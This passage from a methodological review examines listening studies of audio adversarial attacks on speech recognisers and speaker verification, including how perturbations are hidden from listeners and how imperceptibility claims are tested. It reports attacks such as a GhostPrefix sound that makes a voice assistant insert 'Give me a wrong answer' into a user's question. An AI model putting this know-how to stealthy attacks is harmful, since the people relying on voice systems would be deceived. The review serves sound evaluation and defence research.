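The evidence for imperceptibility covers only files fed directly into the recogniser. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that, even with masking, most listeners could plainly hear the perturbations that worked about half the time in simulated rooms.

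Only 6% of listeners in the second study reported noise in the clean recordings, compared with 19% in the first. Qin and colleagues think that hearing some obviously noisy clips made the clean ones seem cleaner. If so, the other clips in the session may also have somewhat raised or lowered the 83%, and neither 6% nor 19% is a fixed property of the recordings. Each rate can be interpreted only alongside the clean rate from the same session.

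Masking reduced the distortion listeners heard but did not hide the perturbation. Listeners who compared the two versions built for playback in rooms said 91% of the time that the masked one had less distortion, but more than four in five listeners still heard noise in it.

*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) describes an "ABX preference test" in which 30 people judged 20 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair were altered, one with masking and one without. Listeners found the masked perturbations less audible, although these had more energy. This is good evidence that energy is a poor guide to what people hear, but it does not show whether listeners could tell the masked clip from the unaltered recording.

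*Dompteur* used a rating test called MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor). Listeners rate several versions of a sound, including an unlabelled copy of the original. If they rate an altered version below this hidden copy, they must have heard a difference, and the size of the gap indicates how much it bothered them. *Dompteur* proposes a defence that forces attackers to make audible changes. Its listeners rated two sets of speech clips, two of music and two of birdsong, and the researchers concluded that the defence pushes perturbations into the audible range. A rating test suits that claim well, but it is less suitable for changes close to the limit of hearing, since audio engineers use MUSHRA mainly for sounds of intermediate quality and have other tests for small flaws.

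### Spoken commands and the −32 decibel convention

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested whether people could hear perturbations that pass the usual decibel check. They attacked a small network that assigns one-second clips to 12 classes: ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", plus "unknown" and "silence". For each class, they computed five universal perturbations, each meant to work on any recording of that class.

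They chose universal perturbations because they thought their first perturbations, computed for individual recordings, were "undoubtedly imperceptible". They did not check this with listeners, so their results apply only to universal perturbations. For seven of the 12 classes, the best perturbation changed the network's classification of more than 70% of new recordings, but for silence it changed less than 20%.

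The perturbations looked acceptable by the convention in earlier papers. Vadillo and Santana used the same peak-based relative loudness as Carlini and Wagner and took −32 decibels as the acceptable limit. The average was below −40 decibels in each of the 11 classes other than silence, and between 89% and 99% of recordings in those classes met the limit. Only 48% met it in the silence class, because the recordings themselves were so quiet.

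#### Measuring the word and the pauses separately

A peak measure depends on the loudest instant of the speech, but a one-second clip of "stop" is mostly near-silence around a short word. Vadillo and Santana therefore split each clip in two. They took the continuous stretch that holds about 95% of the clip's energy as speech and everything before and after it as background. They also replaced the peak with an average over all n samples of a part:

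dB_mean(x) = 20 log₁₀((1/n) Σ|xᵢ|)

The relative level is this value for the perturbation minus the value for the recording.

In an invented example, a word has a peak of 8,000 and an average sample height of 1,000, while the room noise around it averages 20. A steady perturbation has a peak of 40 and an average of 10. The conventional measure gives −46 decibels, well within the limit, and comparing the averages during the word gives −40 decibels. But in the pauses, the perturbation is only 6 decibels below the room noise. A listener would probably notice that the pauses sound different.

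Vadillo and Santana found the same pattern in their clips. Within the speech, nearly all the perturbations were well below −32 decibels on both measures. In the background, the peak measure still looked acceptable, but the average measure was above −32 decibels for a large majority of clips and above −20 for about half.

The researchers' page of sound samples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, gives both figures for each clip. One clip measures −30 decibels by the conventional measure and has a background figure of −13. Another measures −32, which should make it slightly better, but its background figure is −7. To bring the background figure down to −32, they had to lower the conventional measure to −50.

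#### What the 18 listeners heard

Eighteen people who had no part in the research took the listening test. Vadillo and Santana sorted the recordings into quiet, medium and loud by the average amplitude of the samples in each file, not by playback volume. Each person received clips from only one group. On the whole-number scale used earlier, an average below about 320 counted as quiet and one above about 3,200 as loud.

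Each participant did six ABX trials, which makes 36 for each group:

| Recordings | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval | Share heard, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85–99% | 94% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78–98% | 83% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38–72% | 11% |

Listeners were highly confident in more than three quarters of their answers about quiet or medium recordings. For loud recordings, where the perturbation is smaller relative to the speech, they reported low confidence in three quarters of their answers.

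The result for medium recordings is the best evidence against the −32 decibel convention. Quiet recordings are the most likely to miss the limit, so the perturbations people heard in them could be ones that did not meet the convention anyway. This is less plausible for medium recordings, because around 90% or more of them met the limit in nearly every class.

In a separate task, each person listened to 12 single clips, some altered and some not, then named the command and rated from 1 to 5 how natural the clip sounded. The perturbations hardly affected understanding. Participants named the command correctly for about 94% of all clips, and made nine of their 13 mistakes on unaltered clips.

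Listeners rated the altered clips less natural overall, giving a 4 or 5 to only 33% of them, compared with 65.5% of the clean clips. The difference was larger for quiet recordings, where they rated 86.9% of altered clips 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of clean ones. For loud recordings, altered clips received a 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean clips did. The scale ran from a clearly artificial sound to no artificial sound at all, and a 4 allowed for noise from a cheap microphone, so the ratings partly measure whether a clip sounds like a plausible recording.

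All these results come from the 2020 version of the study. The same two researchers, under their full surnames, published a journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022), which reports 36 participants instead of 18. It also concludes that the conventional measures are not a reliable guide to how similar two clips sound.

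### Why "not significantly above chance" is weak evidence

For the loud recordings, Vadillo and Santana calculated that people who only guessed would get at least 20 of 36 right about 31% of the time. They concluded that listeners cannot distinguish these clips from the originals, but the calculation shows only that guessing could explain the result. The interval for accuracy runs up to 72%, so the result is also consistent with listeners hearing the difference in 44% of trials and guessing in the rest.

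A test this small also misses many differences that listeners can hear. With 36 trials, the chance of getting 23 or more right by guessing is almost 7%, and the chance of getting 24 or more right is just over 3%. A result therefore needs at least 24 correct answers to be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose listeners hear the difference in 30% of trials and guess in the rest, which gives a true accuracy of 65%. They would average 23.4 correct answers, just short of the 24 needed, and the test would miss the effect about half the time.

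The next table repeats this calculation for other cases. The last column shows roughly how many independent trials a study would need to detect the effect four times out of five.

| Difference heard in | Accuracy | Chance that 36 trials miss it | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of trials | 55% | about 90% | about 620 |
| 18% of trials | 59% | about 80% | about 190 |
| 30% of trials | 65% | about 50% | about 70 |
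| 50% of trials | 75% | about 10% | about 25 |

An attacker can therefore defend the claim that a change is inaudible more easily when the study is smaller. With six trials, even five correct answers would not be statistically significant.

A better way to support the claim is to choose a limit in advance, such as an accuracy of 55%, and collect enough answers to show that the true value lies below it. Thirty-six trials are far too few. Even with 18 right answers and 18 wrong, the interval reaches about 67%, the accuracy expected if listeners heard a difference in a third of trials and guessed in the rest. If listeners are guessing in every trial, the upper end of the interval drops to 55% only after roughly 400 trials.

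*Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* collected 400 answers, from eight listeners on each of 50 pairs. Their accuracy was 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 59%. This is quite strong evidence against an obvious difference, but it does not rule out that people heard something in 18% of trials and guessed in the rest. The interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes independent answers and eight people judged each pair.

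### A test with audio professionals

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports a more careful test. Its 15 listeners were audio and multimedia researchers at an industrial laboratory who normally work with good headphones. Each did 12 ABX trials with five-second clips of echoing speech with a little background noise. The altered clips came from attacks on three noise-removal models.

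The mean accuracy was 59%, which corresponds to hearing the difference in 18% of trials. Accuracy varied a good deal between listeners and between clips. The lower bound for the true mean was 47.8%, which is below 50%, so accuracy was not significantly above chance.

Fifteen people each judged 12 pairs, and about 106 of the 180 answers were correct. If the answers were independent, this result would be significant, because guessing produces at least that many correct answers only about 1% of the time. The researchers rejected that assumption because every participant heard the same 12 pairs. If one pair contains a faint crackle, most of the 15 may get it right, which is strong evidence about that pair but weak evidence about the attack in general. Similarly, 12 answers from one person with very sharp hearing are evidence about only one listener.

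They used a "pigeonhole" bootstrap instead. It draws 15 listeners at random from the original 15, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 12 pairs in the same way, then calculates the accuracy of the answers in this new sample. After many rounds, 95% of the accuracies were above 47.8%. Because both listeners and clips vary, the range is wider than it would be for 180 independent answers.

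The method is a sound choice, but it makes a null result more likely. The paper acknowledges that less conservative tests might find a significant effect. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, the true accuracy could be near 70%, which would mean that listeners heard a difference in about 40% of trials. The results section says that the study gives "preliminary support" for imperceptibility, which is fair. The conclusion says that the study "validates that our attacks are generally imperceptible", even to audio experts, but 12 pairs of clips are too few to show that.

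The mean accuracy of 59% also does not show which listeners heard the perturbations, or in which clips. If three of the 15 listeners heard every perturbation and the other 12 guessed, the expected accuracy would be 60%. If everyone heard the perturbation in two of the 12 pairs and guessed for the rest, it would be 58%. The mean is consistent with either case, and with all listeners faintly hearing the perturbation in every clip. An attacker could discard two clips with audible perturbations, but three listeners who hear every perturbation would be a serious problem for an attacker who plays one file to a crowd.

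The 59% applies to the most cautious version of the attack, because the perturbations in the listening test also had to meet a stricter limit than those in the main experiments. The researchers lowered the masking thresholds by 16 decibels instead of 12 and made the masking after a loud sound fade twice as fast. For attacks through simulated rooms, they lowered the thresholds by only 6 decibels and heard slight crackling themselves.

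Before the ABX trials, the same people transcribed 18 other clips. Six were altered recordings, six were the noise-removal models' output from clean recordings, and six were the models' output from altered ones. Listeners understood the first two kinds reasonably well but got almost none of the words in the third. Their word accuracy for the third kind was at least 46 percentage points lower than for either of the others, with 95% confidence. People in this study could therefore hear the damage from the attack themselves, whereas the damage from an attack on a speech recogniser shows up only in a transcript.

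### Headphones, volume and practice

How well people do in a listening test also depends on the conditions, which matter most when nobody hears the change. If listeners with good headphones and unlimited time miss a perturbation, people on a noisy bus probably will too, but a perturbation missed on laptop speakers may still be audible through headphones.

Qin and colleagues asked their online participants to wear headphones but could do little to check whether they did. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* recommended headphones without requiring them, and participants used their own devices. Some of the professionals may therefore have listened on equipment that could not reproduce the faintest sounds, which would lower the accuracy.

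Volume is harder to control, because participants can usually set it themselves, and a result at one setting doesn't establish what they would hear at another. Suppose the speech plays at 60 decibels and a steady perturbation at 25. In a quiet room of 30 decibels, the perturbation may go unnoticed even in the pauses. A suspicious listener who turns the volume up by 20 decibels raises the perturbation to 45, well above the noise of the room. The speech is then unpleasantly loud, but tolerable for a five-second clip. Turning the volume down may instead reveal a perturbation that relies on masking by the speech.

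The task is also easier when listeners can replay the clips, because an ABX listener has to remember A and B while X plays, and a short crackle is easy to forget. In a pilot for the study with audio professionals, participants found ten-second clips too long to compare reliably, so the researchers cut them to five seconds. Qin and colleagues let participants replay clips when unsure, to make the test as hard as possible for their own attack.

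Their participants also improved with practice, becoming about 3% better at telling altered from clean clips in the second half of the session. The gain was statistically significant, even though each person did at most 20 tasks. Nobody has much practice at hearing adversarial perturbations, and the audio professionals had only 12 pairs to learn from. A moderator who listened for such sounds every day might do considerably better.

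Participants can sometimes see the audio as well as hear it. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a survey in which 25 of the researchers' colleagues and friends listened to clips through embedded SoundCloud players, which display each clip's waveform. A perturbation that fills the pauses could be visible there, so a participant might call a clip altered without hearing anything wrong.

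Researchers usually add a few easy questions to catch people who aren't paying attention. Qin and colleagues removed three of their 80 participants this way. For this check, the test with audio professionals included two pairs whose perturbations could rise 16 decibels above the masking thresholds. The limit for the real test clips was 32 decibels lower, at 16 decibels below the thresholds. A person could therefore pass the check on poor loudspeakers that made the perturbations in the real clips impossible to hear. A perturbation only slightly above the thresholds would have tested the equipment as well as the listener's attention.

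## Listening tests of whether a recording sounds suspicious

An ABX test gives listeners the original recording to compare with the altered one. A bank employee checking a disputed telephone login usually has only one recording and must judge whether it sounds like an ordinary call. A perturbation can therefore be audible without making anyone suspicious.

### The case for plausibility

Travers and colleagues argue that attackers need plausible recordings rather than imperceptible changes, partly because nobody can fully verify that a change is imperceptible. Even with the same equipment, what the researchers could hear in attack samples depended on the volume and how hard they concentrated.

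A large enough listening test can establish an upper limit on how often a particular group hears a change under particular conditions, and readers often need to know only that limit.

The argument also depends on real listeners rarely having the original, a premise that Travers and colleagues never state outright. It is reasonable for a telephone login, where the bank receives only the altered version, but less so if the attacker starts from a published song or broadcast, because a suspicious listener can look up the original.

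The last premise is that attackers avoid unnecessary work. If the listener would blame a hiss on a bad phone line, the attacker gains nothing by using more computing time to hide it. The recording then only has to sound plausible to listeners trained for the application.

If the premises hold, an attack on a listener who doesn't have the original recording to compare should be tested for plausibility. But a paper that claims people can't hear its perturbation still needs to test whether they can.

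### What 119 trained listeners called abnormal

Travers and colleagues tested plausibility with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. To imitate trained investigators, they first played each worker six clips, two ordinary recordings and four attacks, with the expected ratings. The workers then rated 30 more clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Earlier studies had asked whether clips were clean or noisy, but an ordinary recording can be noisy, and a clean song is out of place in a voice login.

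The researchers excluded anyone who rated a pure tone as normal, admitted answering at random or could not hear the clips properly, which left 119 of 150 people. For the attacks in the table that changed speech, the limit on the perturbation's peak was 100 times the limit in a quieter setting.

| Clips | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, chosen at random | 30.04% |
| Ordinary speech, chosen because it was noisy | 46.22% |
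| Speech altered by the researchers' own attack | 61.77% |
| Speech altered to match another recording's features | 75.63% |
| Song with a hidden command | 93.7% |
| Speech with added tones | 94.4% |

A more conventional attack provides the best evidence that an audible change can be plausible. At the high limit, listeners rated its clips normal about 5 percentage points more often than they did noisy ordinary speech, although Travers and colleagues describe the perturbations as clearly audible.

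At the low limit, listeners rated recordings altered by the conventional attack and by the researchers' own attack as normal almost as often as clean ordinary speech, and at least 13.74 percentage points more often than randomly chosen speech. The researchers may have avoided noisy recordings when choosing which to attack, but not when drawing ordinary recordings at random. This is a likelier explanation for the gap than the perturbations making speech sound more normal.

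How suspicious an attack appears also depends on which ordinary recordings it is compared with. Listeners called the researchers' own attack abnormal 61.77% of the time at the high limit. Correcting for false alarms, as in the same-or-different tests, lowers this to 45% with randomly chosen speech as the baseline and 29% with noisy speech. The unaltered versions of the attacked recordings would have made a better baseline, but the researchers chose the ordinary clips separately. Every listener also rated the same 30 clips in the same order, so each percentage depends on a few recordings and possibly on the clips played before them.

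The figure for added tones is probably too high for a general population, because the researchers had excluded people who considered a pure tone normal and had taught the rest that speech with added tones was abnormal.

### A song at the bank and a song at home

The song in the table comes from an attack called Devil's Whisper. Travers and colleagues list no unaltered song among their clips, so the 93.7% doesn't show that listeners heard the hidden command or any distortion. The listeners may just have objected to music in a voice login. The result is still enough for the researchers' purpose, because they expect a bank's investigator to notice a song playing where a customer should be speaking.

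But Devil's Whisper targeted commercial voice-controlled devices, which people often use in rooms where music is playing. According to Travers and colleagues, its survey found that more than 60% of listeners noticed noise in the songs. The two percentages come from different questions put to different people, so neither can substitute for the other. Someone at home might hear noise in a song without becoming suspicious, because they blame the radio, and a bank employee might report a song that has no audible noise.

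A listener's hearing and equipment also affect whether a recording sounds plausible. A person listening on a laptop may call a clip normal because they miss a perturbation that someone with good headphones hears as a warble no phone line would produce. Travers and colleagues accept that an online study can't control headphones or hearing, but consider this irrelevant to plausibility. Plausibility is still easier to test than imperceptibility because the test needs to cover only one application.

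The rule that an imperceptible change always leaves a recording plausible holds only if the original was plausible. Listeners called noisy ordinary speech abnormal 46% of the time, and they would presumably do so just as often after a change nobody could hear.

A plausibility test can't show that a perturbation is inaudible, even if every listener answers "normal." Those listeners may have clearly heard a hiss and blamed the phone line.

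### Changing the melody of speech

People can hear a change in pitch or rhythm but may still accept it as natural. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) alters the prosody of recordings (the melody, pace and stress of speech) instead of adding noise. It illustrates prosody with an actor's readings of "will you tell me why", in which "tell" lasts 167 milliseconds in the angry version and 225 in the sad one. Someone who heard both would notice the difference, but either could be an ordinary recording.

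In one listening study, 168 people heard 28 speech samples without being told the study's purpose. Twelve samples were single clips, made up of four originals, four versions with altered prosody, and four attacks made by Carlini and Wagner's method. The rest were pairs of clips, and participants had to say whether the same person was speaking in both. One type of pair combined a *SMACK* clip with real speech from the person the attack was meant to impersonate to a speaker-recognition system. Another type replaced the *SMACK* clip with one from an older attack that adds noise.

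| Samples | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Single clips: original speech | 3.77 |
| Single clips: altered prosody | 3.58 |
| Single clips: Carlini and Wagner's method | 1.89 |
| Pairs: two originals, same speaker | 3.82 |
| Pairs: two originals, different speakers | 3.77 |
| Pairs: altered prosody and an original | 3.61 |
| Pairs: older noise attack and an original | 2.17 |

The altered prosody clearly bothered listeners much less than the added noise. The gap between 3.77 and 3.58 is small but may be real. Each average covers 672 ratings, so if individual ratings were independent and typically varied by about one point, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But each average comes from only four clips, so other clips might give a different result.

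Yu and colleagues interpret the ratings as evidence of naturalness, and write that people still perceived clips with longer hidden commands as normal. However, listeners rated only "quality", from worst to best, and a cleanly recorded voice with the stress on the wrong words could reasonably get a 4. They were not asked whether a clip sounded natural, normal or suspicious, or whether it differed from the original.

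The study is therefore evidence that changing prosody harms perceived quality less than adding noise does. It is weaker evidence that the altered recordings sound plausible, and no evidence that listeners missed the change. Yu and colleagues also used NISQA to assess naturalness, but Duan and colleagues found that NISQA scores correlated poorly with human ratings when pitch or rhythm had been changed.

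Plausibility would depend on the setting here too. A stranger might accept a cheerful invitation spoken in a mournful voice, while a friend of the speaker might find the mismatch odder than a faint hiss.

### Listeners who expected everyday sounds

The instructions in a listening test can make people more or less suspicious. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) told 20 online listeners that they would hear normal recordings of everyday sounds. Some clips were ordinary traffic, alarms, crowds and door knocks. The others were adversarial prefixes, short sounds that an attacker plays before someone speaks. The researchers made these from a phone notification tone and a car horn.

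Participants rated how natural each clip sounded, from 1 for completely artificial to 5 for completely natural. They also rated how unusual it was, from 1 for nothing unusual to 5 for clearly artificial or manipulated. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table compares each prefix with the tone or horn it came from.

| Sound | SNR | Naturalness | Unusualness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | not applicable | 4.1 | 1.7 |
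| Prefixes for the base version of Whisper | 12.6 dB | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Prefixes for Omnilingual, a recogniser from Meta | 17.7 dB | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Prefixes for the turbo version of Whisper | 25.1 dB | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the prefixes sounded less natural than the everyday recordings. But they conclude that the prefixes could plausibly blend into everyday settings, because the ratings stayed well below "clearly artificial or manipulated". This is a generous reading, since an average of 3.4 lies between moderately unusual (3) and very unusual (4) on the questionnaire. All three naturalness averages are also on the artificial side of neutral, even though the researchers had told participants that the sounds were normal.

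Average ratings for the prefixes differed from the average for everyday sounds by 1.1 to 1.7 points, a more informative comparison than one with the top of the scale. Part of each difference may come from the original tone and horn rather than their alteration, since the average for everyday sounds covers many other noises and doesn't show how people would have rated these two unaltered. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for every group of prefixes, so some listeners probably found some prefixes quite natural.

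The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to these ratings. Liu and colleagues treat prefixes with a higher ratio as harder to notice, but listeners rated the prefixes with the highest ratio least natural and those with the lowest ratio most natural. Three groups are too few to establish an inverse relation, but the results don't support using the ratio in place of listeners. Liu and colleagues also warn that the ratio doesn't fully capture how perception varies between people, devices and surroundings.

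The overall direction in which the study's instructions biased the ratings is unclear. Telling people that all the clips are normal should make them less suspicious, but asking after every clip whether anything seems artificial should make them more suspicious. The researchers could have measured the effect by playing the same clips to a second group who were told that some were manipulated. The study also doesn't reproduce the situation of an actual victim, who would hear a single tone in the middle of a conversation and have no reason to rate it.

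Liu and colleagues also offer a demonstration without listeners as evidence of stealth. They played a prefix near a voice assistant, whose recogniser added the words "Give me a wrong answer" to the user's question. Zoom's transcription of the same scene contained only the question, which they say confirms that the prefix is "perceptually stealthy". But this shows only that a different recogniser didn't output the extra words. Zoom would probably not transcribe a loud car horn either, though people would hear it clearly.

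### Listeners who searched for an altered word

Listeners in the 20-person *GhostWord* test described earlier had much more reason to be suspicious, because they knew they were looking for a corrupted word. Over their 1,000 answers, they chose the altered word 42.4% of the time, the two unaltered words 17.3% and 14.7%, and "None" 25.6%.

The participants gave 424 correct answers, where guessing would be expected to produce 250, or 25%. The margin is more than 12 standard deviations, each about 14 answers, which is far larger than the paper suggests by describing it as modest. Even people who never chose "None" and guessed among the three words would average only 333.

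The answers are not fully independent, because each person judged 50 clips and 20 people judged each clip. But the difference from 25% is large enough to be statistically significant even if the 1,000 answers counted as only 50 independent ones.

The wrong answers give a rough estimate of how often listeners heard the alteration. The two unaltered words received an average of 16% of the answers each. If listeners who didn't hear the alteration were equally likely to pick any of the three words, about 16% of the answers would be lucky guesses at the altered word. The remaining correct answers, 26% of the total, would come from listeners who heard where the alteration was.

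*GhostWord* is right that listeners could not reliably locate the alteration, since they answered incorrectly more than half the time. But locating a noise is harder than noticing it. Someone may hear a brief hiss without knowing which word it fell on, so these listeners could well have noticed something in more than 26% of the clips. The study can't show how many more, because every clip contained an alteration and "None" was never correct. People who weren't searching for a corrupted word would presumably notice less. The participants also never rated whether the clips sounded suspicious.

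## Comparing what people and recognisers understand

A recogniser may have a high error rate on altered recordings because the recogniser has a weakness or because the speech is too damaged for anyone to understand. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by giving the same clips to people and to the recogniser and comparing their transcripts.

### Four error rates

Comparing people with a recogniser requires error rates for each on both the original and the altered clips, because people and recognisers also make mistakes on ordinary recordings.

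Suppose a taxi company uses a recogniser to transcribe recorded phone bookings. Researchers take 200 messages, containing 2,000 words in total, and use an attack to make an altered copy of each. The recogniser gets 100 words wrong in the originals and 1,300 in the copies. People transcribing the same messages get 60 words wrong in the originals and 100 in the copies. A second attack causes as many recogniser errors as the first, but people get 1,000 words wrong in its copies.

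| | Original clips | Altered clips | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, either attack | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| People, first attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| People, second attack | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The first attack raises the recogniser's error rate by 0.58 more than people's, so nearly all of the failure is specific to the recogniser. The second raises it by only 0.13 more than people's, and much of the failure comes from damage to the speech.

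The averages don't show exactly how much, because people and the recogniser may fail on different messages. Suppose, for simplicity, that every transcript is either completely right or completely wrong. Under the second attack, people then fail on 100 of the 200 messages and the recogniser on 130. If the recogniser's failures include all 100 messages that people get wrong, it fails alone on 30. But the overlap could be as small as 30 messages, in which case the recogniser fails alone on 100. A study can settle this by comparing the transcripts message by message.

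Each listener should also hear only one version of a message, since someone who has just heard the original will find the altered copy easier to follow.

Human error rates also depend on who listens. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) gives an extreme example that doesn't involve an attack. Eight Czech speakers transcribed 25 recordings, each one to three words long, of a person with severely impaired speech whom they didn't know. Their average CER was 1.182, so they understood almost nothing. The best listener, who was used to the speaker's voice and knew roughly what to expect, had a CER of 0.423. A study that relied only on strangers would conclude that these recordings were unintelligible, even though the experienced listener understood some of what was said.

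### What ordinary noise does to both

A recogniser may have more trouble than people with noise of any kind. An attack would then look successful on the four error rates even if the perturbation were ordinary hiss.

De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, compared transcriptions by 20 listeners and seven recognisers. They took 30 recordings, averaging 11 seconds, and added background noise at signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 decibels. They also ran the noisy versions through five noise-removal models. Each person transcribed three clips of each kind and could replay them. The table shows word error rates converted from the paper's accuracy figures, with the error for any single clip capped at 100%. The last column is for the noise-removal model whose output people transcribed most accurately.

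| | Clean | Noisy | Rise | After noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 9.5 | 18.8% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 36.4 | 28.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 25.9 | 18.9% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 4.0 | 8.6% |
| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 | 10.2% |

The error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose by 16 percentage points more than people's, even though nobody had attacked these recordings. Parakeet, a recogniser trained on about 120,000 hours of English speech, handled the noise better than the listeners did. Whether recognisers appear to have a special weakness therefore depends partly on which one researchers test.

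Noise removal lowered wav2vec 2.0's error rate by about 11 points but raised people's by about 4. Someone who used wav2vec 2.0 to judge intelligibility would wrongly conclude that noise removal had made the speech easier for people to understand.

Newer recognisers followed human results more closely. For individual recordings, the correlation between a recogniser's accuracy and people's was 0.73 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.85 for Whisper Large v3 Turbo. But nobody had optimised these recordings against a recogniser. An attack searches for exceptions where the recogniser fails and people do not, so these correlations can't be applied to altered recordings.

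People sometimes do better than modern recognisers in bad conditions. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people hired online transcribed New Jersey licence plate numbers from recordings degraded by compression and transmission errors. They generally did better than Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper. One plausible reason is that recent recognisers have learned to work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, which doesn't help with licence plates because the other characters give no clues to a missing one. The two studies also degraded the audio in different ways, which may be part of the explanation.

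#### Adding a matched-noise control

Researchers can allow for sensitivity to noise by testing a third version of each clip, with random noise added at the same level as the perturbation. Suppose this noise raises the recogniser's error rate in the taxi example from 0.05 to 0.30 and leaves people's at 0.05. Loudness alone then accounts for 0.25 of the recogniser's rise, and the remaining 0.35 comes from the shape of the perturbation.

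This control matters most for loud perturbations. White noise at 20 decibels barely affected wav2vec 2.0 in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, while the louder noise used by de Oliveira and colleagues made it transcribe nearly a third of words incorrectly.

Studies need to play the matched random noise to listeners as well as to the system under attack, because perturbations of equal strength aren't necessarily equally audible. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial or random perturbations of the same strength. They preferred the adversarial versions, particularly at higher strengths.

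### Backwards speech and five recognisers

*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (Tay, Ng and colleagues, 2021) reports all four error rates for an unusually simple attack. The attack adds a reversed copy of a recording to the original, either at the same level or 5 to 20 decibels lower. The paper compares human transcribers with five recognisers that are now outdated, including DeepSpeech and Kaldi.

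The paper's main result is an average WER of 0.64 for the recognisers and 0.28 for people. The recognisers also did much worse than people on the unaltered recordings, so not all of this difference is due to the attack. The table averages the paper's results over the five recognisers. Its last row shows the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which Tay and colleagues used for comparison.

| Clips | Recognisers | People | Recognisers' rise | People's rise |
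|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.07 | | |
| Reversed speech at the same level | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 dB lower | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 10 dB lower | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 15 dB lower | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 20 dB lower | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The figures of 0.64 and 0.28 match the averages only if those averages include the unaltered clips. For only the clips with reversed speech, the averages are 0.70 and 0.32, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.27 on the original recordings, so the attack added only about 0.11.

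The average also mixes different cases. At the same level, the reversed speech harmed people's transcripts at least as much as the recognisers', so that version mostly damages the speech. When the reversed speech was 15 decibels lower, people's error rate hardly changed while the recognisers' rose by 0.17, which is better evidence of a weakness in the recognisers. Tay and colleagues also prefer this setting, but they say it fools recognisers more than Carlini and Wagner's attack does. Their results contradict this, because all five recognisers had a lower WER with the reversed speech than with that attack.

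The human figures are less certain than they look in the table. Seven people each transcribed 34 clips of a single kind, and there were seven kinds, so each figure apparently comes from one person. Part of the difference between 0.28 and 0.10 could therefore reflect how carefully two people typed. The overall trend is still believable, because human errors fall steadily as the reversed speech gets quieter.

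A person can easily follow one voice while hearing another babble behind it, so an accurate human transcript doesn't show that the distortion is imperceptible. Tay and colleagues also suggest that it may be, because people transcribed the clips better than the recognisers did, but their annotators never had to say whether they heard anything odd. The computed similarity score doesn't settle the question either, because it was 0.9999 out of 1 even at the loudest setting, where the human transcript had a WER of 0.77.

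### Equal transcripts and audible noise

Even when people transcribe the original and altered clips equally well, a separate test is needed to check whether they can hear the alteration. Vadillo and Santana's participants could usually name the command in an altered clip, but when the recording was quiet, they almost always heard that it differed from the original.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of understanding and sound quality. The attack hid a chosen sentence from listeners by keeping the perturbation near the masking thresholds, which it could exceed by up to 0, 20 or 40 decibels.

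For the transcription test, 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room each typed out 21 clips: nine originals, nine altered clips, and three containing only the perturbation. They could replay every clip. The listeners made a fair number of mistakes on the originals because none was a native English speaker and the sentences were difficult. Their WER was 12.59% for original clips and 12.61% for altered ones.

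The recogniser Kaldi transcribed every altered clip in the test as the attacker's sentence. Its error rate on the original clips matters less than it would for an untargeted attack, because a recogniser is very unlikely to produce the attacker's exact sentence through an ordinary mistake.

Schönherr and colleagues found no significant difference between the two human error rates, which are almost identical. With 198 transcripts of each kind, their test could still miss a true rise of up to about 3 percentage points if the WER typically varied by 15 points between transcripts. That rise would be far smaller than the error of a recogniser that outputs an entirely different sentence.

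The listeners also showed no sign of understanding the hidden sentence. They heard no speech in the clips that contained only the perturbation. Their transcripts of the altered clips had a WER far above 100% when measured against the attacker's text. The few matching words were common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original sentence.

But people could hear that something had changed. In the second test, 30 listeners rated speech, music and birdsong in a MUSHRA test like the one in *Dompteur*. The researchers excluded three who could not reliably pick out the best or worst version. The others nearly always gave the hidden original the full 100 points and usually rated the altered versions lower. However, the altered versions of one birdsong recording often scored about as well as the original.

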